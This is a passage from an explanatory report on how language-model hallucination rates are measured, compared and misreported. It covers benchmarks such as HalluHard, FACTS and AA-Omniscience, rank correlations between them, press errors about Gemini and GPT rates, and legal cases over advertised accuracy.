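| Law questions not answered correctly | 100 | 300 |
| Share of those with a wrong answer | 10% | 20% |
| Software questions not answered correctly | 300 | 100 |
| Share of those with a wrong answer | 70% | 80% |
| Published rate | 55% | 35% |

In both subjects, Model X is less likely to guess than Model Y, but its overall rate is 20 points higher. Most of X's failures are in software, where both models guess often, while most of Y's are in law, where both guess less often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can arise because each model's rate covers only the questions that model failed, and these differ between the models. Weighting the two subjects equally removes the problem and gives rates of 40% for X and 50% for Y. AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics, so a buyer who cares about one of them should look for the rate on that topic.

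### Conversations with and without web search

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two answers, so every conversation has three turns.

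Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as output supported by neither the supplied documents nor the model's learned knowledge, much as HalluLens does. To make this checkable, the test requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim. Even a true claim counts as hallucinated if its source is missing, is misdescribed, or doesn't support it. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so for those the whole response fails if it includes even one package or function that doesn't exist.

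The judge, GPT-5 mini, searches the web and reads the full text of the sources, including PDFs. On about 120 claims from ten answers about research, it agreed with people 97% of the time on whether the reference was sound and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two human annotators agreed with each other 94% and 93% of the time on these questions, respectively.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the three citation-based subjects and checked five claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims per subject. They used all 200 coding conversations, which gave 600 responses. The table shows results for the two models they tested both with and without search, though both models now have successors.

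| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered both average hallucination rates in this table and six of the eight individual rates. The exceptions are GPT-5.2's legal rate, which rose by 2.1 points, and Opus's coding rate, which rose by 3.3. A report could cite these increases as evidence that search raises the rate, but the margins of error on the differences are at least 3.4 and 5 points, so both could easily be chance. The decreases in research and medicine, which range from 23 to 56 points, are unlikely to be chance. Overall, the table indicates that search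 lowers the rate, and it provides no good evidence that search raises it in any subject.

Search also changes which model has the lower average hallucination rate, from GPT-5.2 without search to Opus with it. The averages are hard to interpret because the rate is a share of claims in three subjects but a share of whole responses in coding.

Search was much better at eliminating bad references than at making claims match their sources. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28% to 6%, but the share whose content the source did not support fell only from 74% to 52%. For Opus, the share with unsupported content fell from 84% to 30%. Fan and colleagues think the models' choice of sources may explain the difference between the models. Opus cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them in PDFs that the models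 couldn't open. If so, part of Opus's advantage comes from citing sources that are easier to read, and a researcher who needs the original papers might not benefit from it.

Other test conditions also affected the results:

- Reasoning: On legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 46% with reasoning turned off, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus stayed between 45% and 46% at every setting tested. The two models can therefore look equal or 19 points apart, depending on the settings.
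- Length of the conversation: Rates rose in later turns where the models had to cite sources, partly because they repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later. In coding, rates fell, probably because the requests became narrower.
- Obscure or invented subjects: In a separate set of 350 short questions, models more often declined to answer about invented artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. A test that asks only about invented things may therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

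The choice of questions can greatly change a model's measured hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family gets about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, whose topics are well documented online. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning has a rate of 65%. HalluHard's questions are much harder, but its citation requirement also makes the standard stricter, so the gap reflects both differences.

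Different tests can also produce nearly the same rate. HalluHard took most of its legal questions from the study by Magesh and colleagues, in which Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of questions. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on HalluHard's legal questions without search is almost identical, but it is a share of claims in three-turn conversations, so the similar rates don't show that the two systems are equally reliable.

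### Changing the wording

Changing the instructions about uncertainty can change a model's hallucination rate even when the questions stay the same, as Kim and colleagues found when they allowed two small models to say "I don't know". AA-Omniscience encourages models to admit ignorance, Vectara gives them a sentence to use when declining, and HalluHard requires citations. Differences between a model's rates on these tests may therefore partly reflect the different instructions.

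Changing the prompt without changing the task has a less visible effect. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 older open models on eight sets of factual questions, mostly multiple-choice. They shuffled the answer options or the examples in the prompt, or paraphrased the text. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but many individual answers did. They call this prompt multiplicity and measure it with "ambiguity", the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt produce different answers.

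On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both about 35% accurate, and their accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between prompts. But changing the prompt changed Llama 2's answers to 61% of the questions and Llama 3's to 31%. For the largest model in each of the six families, the share of questions with changed answers (ambiguity) ranged from 17% on TruthfulQA to 61% on Med-HALT.

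A question counts as ambiguous if even one prompt produces a different answer, as when nine of ten prompts produce answer A and one produces B. Adding prompts can therefore raise measured ambiguity but never lower it. Because this measure is so strict, Ganesh and colleagues also calculate self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer. In this example, 36 of the 45 pairs of prompts match, or 80%, which just meets their threshold for a consistent answer. By this less strict measure, models with accuracies of 25% to 30% gave consistently correct answers to only about 15% to 20% of the questions.

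The study is good evidence that individual answers can change even when the average stays stable. It is weaker evidence about current chatbots, which are far more capable than these models and usually write their answers instead of choosing from a list. The finding also applies only to neutral changes such as shuffling, because a prompt that tells the model it may decline to answer is meant to change the average.

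Retrieval can make a model's answers less consistent. When Ganesh and colleagues gave the models documents from Wikipedia, errors fell overall, but different wordings of a question sometimes retrieved different documents. The models' answers to some questions that they had consistently got wrong now varied. A test of a search tool should therefore include several wordings of each question, even if the model is consistent without search.

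### Asking the same question again

For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks and annotated repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

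Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But the fact-checkers found outdated information presented as current, and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. They also found a handful of cases where a model was clearly inconsistent, including one where it abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A test on a single day could have recorded only such a model's best or worst performance.

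Daily testing alone can't show why an answer changed. The cause could be chance, an update to the model, different search results or a real change in the facts. Full Fact could separate chance from the other causes by asking each question several times on the same day. If answers differ as much within a day as between days, chance is enough to explain the changes.

Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of repetition in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy prompts, grouped into 136 families of four related prompts. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark compares how often a model gets a family right at least once with how often it gets a family right every time.

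The five best of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and solved every family at least once. But they were right every time on only 80.5% to 92.4% of families, averaging 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

Much of this gap comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent attempts has an 89% chance of being right on all four, which is close to the average of the top five. Even the best model failed at least once in about one in thirteen families, but the share of its single answers that were wrong is much smaller. The result therefore doesn't support Rojas's statement that about one in thirteen easy questions trips up even the best model. The single-attempt figure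 is more relevant to someone who asks a question once, and the stricter figure to a company that runs the same check every day.

The exam also doesn't represent easy questions in general, because each family began with a prompt that had tripped up at least one of five models in four attempts. Four of those models were from Google or Anthropic and one was from OpenAI, so the selection may have slightly favored OpenAI's newer models, two of which came first and second. The exam counts any wrong answer, not just hallucinations, and 73% of the errors involved visual perception. It is still relevant to hallucination rates because it shows that a rate from one attempt per question doesn't measure how often a model would get the same question wrong over repeated attempts.

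### Changing one thing at a time

When a test changes, its maker should at least run the same systems on both versions. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), which compares companies that host open-weight models, does this. Its overall scores moved by 1.6 points on average across the 45 hosted models tested on both versions. Vectara also retested many older models on its new texts. Retesting the same systems shows the total effect of an update, but not which part caused it.

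Separating the causes takes intermediate runs. In Vectara's case, that would mean running the old and new prompts on both the old and new texts, with the same version of HHEM and the same version of each model. Suppose one model had these rates:

| | Old texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 2% | 12% |
| New prompt | 1% | 9% |

Changing both the texts and the prompt would raise the published rate from 2% to 9%. The new texts add 10 points with the old prompt (from 2% to 12%) but only 8 with the new one (from 1% to 9%). The new prompt lowers the rate by 1 point on the old texts and by 3 on the new ones, which are harder. The effect of the texts therefore depends on the prompt, and readers can see this only if all four rates are published.

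Using the same questions for both conditions makes a comparison more precise. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong with one prompt and 80 wrong with another. If each prompt had been tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the 2-point difference would be about 2.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With the same questions, the tester can set aside those on which both prompts had the same result. If the model got 70 questions wrong with both prompts, 30 only with the first and 10 only with the second, the margin falls to about 1.2 points, and the second prompt is probably better.

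For estimating an overall rate, adding new questions is more useful than repeating old ones. Suppose a chatbot has a 50% chance of error on a fifth of all possible questions and never errs on the rest, so its true error rate is 10%. Asking 22 questions once a day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers, but the margin of error is about 8 percentage points because the result depends heavily on which 22 questions the tester picked. Asking 1,540 different questions once each reduces the margin to 1.5 points. Repeats are still necessary for measuring consistency, so a tester with a fixed budget could ask most questions once and a random subset many times.

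The tester also has to keep the system itself the same. The same model can perform differently on different hosts, because hosting companies may compress it or limit the length of its answers to save money, and some introduce bugs. Of the 103 hosted versions that Artificial Analysis tested, 24 scored significantly below its own copy of the same model. A company comparing two prompts should use one host, fix the reasoning effort and search settings, and alternate between the prompts on the same days. If it finishes testing one prompt before starting the other, an unannounced update in between could look like an effect of the wording.

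## Comparing rankings between benchmarks

Public leaderboards each have their own standard, formula, judge and questions, so it would help a company choosing a model to know whether one that does well on one leaderboard also does well on the others. The table below gives results for eight models from late 2025. AA-Omniscience and Vectara's longer texts date from November 2025, FACTS from December 2025 and HalluHard from February 2026. The HalluHard rates are for models without web search, and GPT-5's is for the version with reasoning.

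| Model | AA-Omniscience, correct | AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | Vectara, hallucination rate | FACTS Parametric, accuracy | FACTS Grounding, accuracy | HalluHard, hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 13.6% | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 15.1% | 55.8% | 69.6% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | – | 30.6% | 62.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | over 10% | 29.0% | 61.8% | 65.6% |
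| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | over 10% | 58.6% | 54.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | – | 33.2% | 54.8% | – |
| GPT-5 mini | – | – | – | 16.0% | 58.3% | 75.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | – | – | – | 79.5% |

No model leads every column. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience and the highest on HalluHard. Rankings also differ between AA-Omniscience and FACTS Parametric, although both test recall of short facts. Claude Opus 4.5 got more questions right than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience but scored 25 points lower than GPT-5 on FACTS Parametric.

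### Rankings under different standards

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two tests place the same models: it is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The correlations and 95% intervals in this section are new calculations from the benchmarks' published scores. Only two models in the table have exact rates on both AA-Omniscience and Vectara's leaderboard, which is too few for a correlation. FACTS allows a better comparison because Cheng and colleagues ran the same 15 models on all four of its tests.

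| Pair of FACTS tests | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding and Parametric | 0.28 | −0.28 to 0.70 |
| Grounding and Search | 0.04 | −0.48 to 0.54 |
| Grounding and Multimodal | 0.54 | −0.01 to 0.83 |
| Parametric and Search | 0.23 | −0.32 to 0.67 |
| Parametric and Multimodal | 0.54 | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Search and Multimodal | −0.10 | −0.58 to 0.44 |

None of the six correlations is clearly above zero, but the intervals are so wide that most pairs could still be moderately related. The intervals should probably be a little wider still, because several models come from the same family and are not independent.

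Counting pairs of models makes the 0.28 more concrete. The fifteen models form 105 pairs, and Grounding and Parametric rank 62 of them in the same order. The better of two models on Grounding is therefore also the better one on Parametric 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

FACTS also allows an indirect comparison between AA-Omniscience and Vectara. Cheng and colleagues report how often each model declined to answer a Parametric question, so its hallucination rate can be calculated with AA-Omniscience's formula. The correlation between the ranking by that rate and the Grounding ranking is only 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55). A model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know a fact therefore seems only weakly related to how well it sticks to a document.

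### Rankings under the same standard

Tests that share a standard can agree much better. Bao and colleagues printed Vectara's ranking of their ten models beside their own. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.90 (0.54 to 0.98) when only unwanted hallucinations count, 0.96 when questionable ones also count, and 0.87 when benign ones count too. Vectara's classifier and the human annotators put the models in much the same order under all three definitions.

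This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because FaithBench took its passages and summaries from Vectara's leaderboard. People and a classifier ranked the same models similarly on overlapping texts, which doesn't show that the ranking would hold for other documents. The agreement also may not be stable. Vectara's leaderboard and the human labels put 5 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders in this comparison, but 16 of 45 in the later one in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The two comparisons used different human labels, and the leaderboard may also have changed between them, since Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* has separate rankings for two versions of the classifier.

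Benchmarks that share a standard can still rank different models first. A third board, Galileo's Hallucination Index, placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet first among proprietary models. According to Bao and colleagues, the same model was sixth of ten on Vectara's board and fourth on their own strict count, behind two OpenAI models in both cases.

When the formula, judge and instructions stay the same, changing the questions barely changes the models' ranking. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' Net Scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1 and found an ordinary correlation of 0.991. Rankings are nearly as similar across HalluHard's subjects. For the 15 model configurations that Fan and colleagues tested without search, the rank correlation is 0.95 between legal and research questions (0.81 to 0.99) and 0.86 between legal and coding questions (0.57 to 0.96), even though the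 coding rate counts whole responses instead of claims.

Both sets include very weak and very strong models, which makes high correlations easier to get. HalluHard's set also includes several models twice, with and without reasoning. Still, the contrast with FACTS suggests that changing the subject affects rankings less than changing the task.

### Does AA-Omniscience accuracy track SimpleQA Verified?

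AA-Omniscience accuracy and SimpleQA Verified both measure factual knowledge without tools, but the limited evidence on whether their rankings agree is mixed. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, September 2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro led with an F-score of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. FACTS Parametric, which uses an adapted version of SimpleQA's grading scheme, puts these two models in the same order, with F-scores of 63.8 and 59.7. But when AA-Omniscience came out two months after SimpleQA Verified, its most accurate models were GPT-5 and Grok 4, tied at 39%.

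Five models in the table have scores on both AA-Omniscience and FACTS Parametric. The two benchmarks' rankings of these models have a correlation of only 0.36 when based on accuracy, but 0.70 when based on hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience calculates it. Five models are too few to support a firm conclusion, since random rankings would produce a correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time.

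Changing the instructions in the prompt could easily change the ranking of models. The research group Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified itself and reports plain accuracy. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, when given the questions without any instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku's accuracy therefore could not have exceeded 18%, even if it could have answered more of the questions correctly.

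In August 2026 Epoch AI therefore began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. The models it retested had declined 15% of questions on average, and with the new instruction they declined under 1%. AA-Omniscience gives nearly the opposite instruction, that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Epoch's accuracy now measures how often a model answers correctly when encouraged to guess, while AA-Omniscience's also depends on how often the model declines to answer. The two rankings could differ most for models that often decline, such as Haiku, even if both tests measured knowledge perfectly.

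### Why the rankings disagree

The simplest explanation for differing rankings is that the benchmarks test different abilities. Remembering a boxer's record, finding it through several searches and summarizing a report about it are separate skills, and a developer can improve one without the others. But the formula used to score the models also affects their ranking. The next table compares the rankings of the same 15 models on FACTS Parametric and FACTS Search when only the measure used to rank them changes.

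| Measure | Correlation between Parametric and Search | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.23 | −0.32 to 0.67 |
| Wrong answers, of questions attempted | −0.03 | −0.53 to 0.49 |
| Wrong answers, of questions not answered correctly | 0.69 | 0.21 to 0.90 |
| Questions declined | 0.79 | 0.41 to 0.94 |

A model's willingness to decline memory questions is a good predictor of its willingness to decline search questions, but its accuracy on memory questions predicts its accuracy on search questions poorly, if at all. AA-Omniscience's formula (third row) mostly reflects how often a model declines when it can't answer, which probably explains why it is more stable than the rate over attempted questions (second row). For the rate over attempted questions, the Parametric ranking does not predict the Search ranking.

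The way a test maker selects questions can also lower a model's rank. FACTS Search excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. For one group of questions, Cheng and colleagues also discarded any that a Gemini model could answer with search. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last of the 15 models on Search and Gemini 2.5 Pro came thirteenth, although they took the top two places on Grounding. Without these two models, the correlation between Grounding and Search rises from 0.04 to 0.54 (−0.06 to 0.85). This shows how much a correlation over 15 models can depend on two of them, but it is not a fair test, because the two were left out after seeing the results.

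SimpleQA Verified spreads this effect more evenly across developers, because when choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues favored those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong.

Judges are another source of disagreement between rankings. Cheng and colleagues checked their two Grounding judges against human ratings of 320 responses. The published scores imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 unsupported responses and wrongly failed 69 of the 252 supported ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly failed 42. Errors this frequent make it harder to distinguish between models.

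The two judges were also tested, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came second and GPT-5 third. Favoritism may have played a part, but it is unlikely to fully explain Gemini's rank. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, gives Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest hallucination rate of 12 selected models, 6.3%. On Vectara's longer texts, judged by Vectara's own classifier, the related Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked first at launch. Judges from different companies therefore favored small Gemini models, which is good evidence that these models stay close to the text they are given.

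The same model name can refer to different settings. On HalluHard, GPT-5 has an average rate of 64.8% with reasoning, slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 65.6%. Without reasoning, its rate is 71.8%, worse than both Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Settings may also explain Claude Opus 4.5's poor result on FACTS Parametric. The FACTS results label Sonnet 4.5 as "Thinking" but not Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 may have run without extended reasoning.

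### When two ranks are a tie

Some disagreement is only chance. On HalluHard's legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 ranks second of the 15 configurations without search, with a hallucination rate of 44.8%, and GPT-5 with reasoning ranks fifth, with 46.9%. Fan and colleagues checked up to 1,500 claims for each. The margin of error on the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ independent claims is:

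1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Opus leads GPT-5 by 2.1 points, but with 1,500 claims for each model, the margin of error on that difference is 3.6 points. The interval runs from 1.5 points in GPT-5's favor to 5.7 points in Opus's favor. It includes zero, so the data can't show which model is better. The third- and fourth-place models fall between these two, so all four are effectively tied for second. GPT-5.2 with reasoning is clearly first at 33.5%, more than 11 points ahead of Opus.

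The true margin of error is probably wider than 3.6 points, because the claims come from only 100 conversations and errors within a conversation tend to be correlated. If each conversation supplies 15 claims and the correlation between errors in the same conversation is 0.1, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 14 × 0.1), or about 1.5, to roughly 5.6 points.

Two models are not necessarily tied when their separate intervals overlap, though they are often treated that way. On FACTS Grounding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.8% and GPT-5 mini 58.3%, each with a margin of 2.3 points, so the intervals overlap. But the margin on the difference is √(2.3² + 2.3²), or about 3.3 points. Sonnet is probably better, since the gap of 3.5 points is slightly larger than that margin. Comparing the two models question by question would probably narrow the margin.

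### The argument over a single score

FACTS averages its four tests into one "FACTS Score". Cheng and colleagues say the average makes comparison easier, but that looking at the tests separately gives the fullest picture. The average is harder to game than a single test's score, because declining to answer and answering vaguely both lower it. It is also less noisy. The margins on GPT-5's four scores run from 1.6 to 3.5 points, while the margin on their average is about 1.2.

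The main objection to using an average is that it can hide the difference a buyer cares about. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, for example, have nearly the same average but opposite strengths.

Weighting the tests equally also doesn't give them equal influence. Parametric scores range from 16% to 76%, while Search scores range only from 60% to 84%, so differences on Parametric affect the average more. The FACTS Score ranking correlates at 0.92 with the Parametric ranking but only 0.37 with the Search ranking. Averaging each model's four ranks instead of its percentages would move GPT-5 mini from twelfth place to eighth and GPT-4.1 from seventh to eleventh. Neither method is wrong, and choosing between them is a matter of judgment, as is choosing the tests.

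Even one test's score can combine coverage of facts with contradictions, which a buyer would want to compare separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads FACTS Multimodal with 46.9% accuracy, largely because it covers the essential facts more often than most other models. But 41% of its responses contain a contradiction, the closest thing to a hallucination that the test measures, compared with 35% for GPT-5 mini.

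The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* also covers both standards, testing 37 Chinese and American models for factual and faithfulness hallucinations. It ranked GPT-5's "Thinking" and "Auto" modes first and second. A buyer who saw only that ranking would not expect GPT-5's hallucination rates of 81% on AA-Omniscience and 15.1% on Vectara's texts, where more than 25 other models did better. An overall score helps a buyer shortlist models for mixed work if the separate scores appear beside it. For a single use, such as summarizing contracts, tests of other tasks mostly add noise.

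### What a buyer can infer from one rank

A high rank on one test is fairly good evidence that a model will do well on new questions of the same kind, with the same instructions and settings. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model will do on a different task, such as summarizing documents if the test measured recall of facts.

The difference between two models' hallucination rates matters more than how many places apart they rank. On HalluHard's legal questions, the gap between the first and second models is more than five times the gap between the second and fifth. A buyer should treat models within the margin of error of each other as tied and choose between them on price, speed or a trial with its own material.

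A model's tendency to guess or decline carries over to other questions better than its accuracy does. If a model almost never declines on one test, buyers can expect it to guess on others too, unless the instructions change. Epoch AI found that one short instruction can nearly eliminate declining, so buyers should test for this tendency with the prompt they plan to use.

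## Judging hallucination claims in marketing, procurement and law

Most people see hallucination rates in news stories, advertisements or sales pitches, without the formula. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported on November 13 that Google's model hallucinated "at 4.2% on factual questions" in AA-Omniscience v1.1. Artificial Analysis calculates its rate only over the questions a model did not answer correctly, so the figure is not the share of all questions that got a false answer, as a reader would naturally assume. The number also probably belongs to a different model.

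Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published two weeks earlier, gives Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% and an accuracy of 58%. The model with a rate of 4% was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced in September. Voss described 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, and this also fits Argon, whose accuracy was 48%. If the figure is Argon's, Argon gave a wrong answer to about 2% of all questions.

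The two mistakes nearly cancel out. Carbon answered just under 5% of all questions wrongly, so a reader who believed the article would have had roughly the right idea of Carbon, by accident. Anyone who compared the number with other models' rates, though, would have been badly misled. OpenAI reported the same 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on its internal benchmark, but Astra's rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1 is 50%.

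Other coverage of Carbon contained smaller errors. Voss called the model unreleased, but *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google had made it generally available on November 10. Martindale (2026) described Carbon as the "least likely to hallucinate" in the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, but Argon's rate was lower.

A claim about Argon's hallucination rate should also state the version of the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% on the original questions. A month later, on version 1.1, it was 4%. Argon's wrong answers fell from about 8% of all questions to about 2%, while its accuracy hardly changed. Removing questions that models could already answer doesn't affect the rate, so the new and revised questions may have suited Argon, or Google may have changed the model.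 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50% between the two versions, so no general conversion between them is possible.

### The opposite mistake

A model can also look much worse than it is if a reader mistakes its hallucination rate for the share of all questions it answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the original test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions.

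| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Declined or partly answered | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, v1.1 | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5, original test | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |

Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* states that the model produced 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That figure is 86 divided by 57, but the two percentages have different denominators. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65. GPT-5.5 gave roughly two false answers for every three correct ones, which is still a poor record.

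*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* mistakenly describes the hallucination rate as a share of all answers. The mistake is easy to catch with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because its accuracy and hallucination rate add up to more than 100%. This check doesn't work for cautious models such as Argon, whose 48% and 4% add up to only 52%.

Summaries of summaries omit the denominator. A chapter highlight in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, gives hallucination rates from 22% to 94% for 26 models without stating what the percentages are of. Voss attributes the 22% to Grok 4.2, writing that it hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. If the data come from AA-Omniscience, as Voss also writes, the 22% is again a share of the questions that Grok failed to answer correctly.

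### The Pieces settlement

The people who made these errors had nothing to sell, but in 2024 the state of Texas examined a rate that a vendor had advertised. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, the company's website advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000, so they don't show how a critical hallucination differs from a severe one.

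The Texas Attorney General's office announced in September 2024 that its investigation had found the metrics "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals about the products' safety. The announcement does not give a rate the state considered correct. According to Quarles' *Texas Attorney General Obtains Settlement of Alleged False and Misleading Statements*, Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its figures were accurate.

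The company also objected that the press release was inconsistent with the agreement, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports. The objection had some basis, because the press release states that Pieces "made deceptive claims", while the state alleges in the agreement only that the claims "may have violated" its consumer protection law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. No court decided who was right, and Pieces paid nothing.

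The rate Pieces advertised is still hard to judge because its unit is unclear. The company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was a share of summaries, fewer than 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. If it was a share of claims and each summary made 20, the limit would be 1,080 severe hallucinations.

The method raises a more serious doubt. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company drew random summaries, had an AI model flag any that might contain a severe hallucination, and sent the flagged ones to a physician. The physician would therefore never have seen the hallucinations that the model missed. If severe errors occurred in 1 summary in 10,000 and the model caught a tenth of them, the company would have measured 1 in 100,000 in good faith, a tenth of the true rate. A count like this supports the claim only if someone has also measured what share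 of severe errors the flagging model catches.

The sample would also have to be enormous. If a system has an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p:

outputs needed, all free of severe errors = 3 ÷ claimed rate

For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is 300,000 summaries. A physician who spent five minutes on each would need 25,000 hours, more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces may have had enough summaries, but only automatic screening could have covered so many, so the measured rate would depend on how many hallucinations the screening missed.

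The settlement applies for five years. Whenever Pieces refers to a metric in its marketing, directly or indirectly, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated. Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor (Fox, *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*). It must also tell customers about its products' limitations and potentially harmful uses (HIPAA Journal). In return, the state released its claims over the metrics (Holland & Knight, 2024).

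None of this sets a maximum error rate. The agreement describes hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", which is broad enough that a summary with no false statements could count if it left out a penicillin allergy. But the agreement doesn't require Pieces to use that definition in its metrics. The company could presumably advertise the same rate again if the claim was true and it explained what "severe" meant and how it had counted.

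### Later cases

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a related case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and the model behind the tool was suited only to academic writing. The FTC's order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The same problem arises with hallucination rates. A low rate on short news articles does not support a claim about hospital records, just as a good score on academic essays would not have supported a claim about text in general.

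Texas's settlement with Pieces mainly requires an explanation of the metric, whereas the FTC's order against Workado requires evidence that fits the claim. A buyer needs both, because a vendor can define a rate clearly without having evidence for it, or have good evidence that applies to a different use from the buyer's.

A defamation case can be about a single false statement, so a low hallucination rate may not help the developer much. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued after a journalist received ChatGPT output falsely stating that a legal complaint accused the host of embezzlement. A state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the output.

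A year later, in May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich reached a different result, according to Voss. It held Google directly liable for harmful hallucinations in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. The court treated the text as Google's "own statement" rather than as a search result, which removed a protection that search engines had relied on. Voss's article is secondhand and has errors elsewhere, so the judgment itself is a safer basis for changing a product. It is also unclear how far other courts will follow the ruling.

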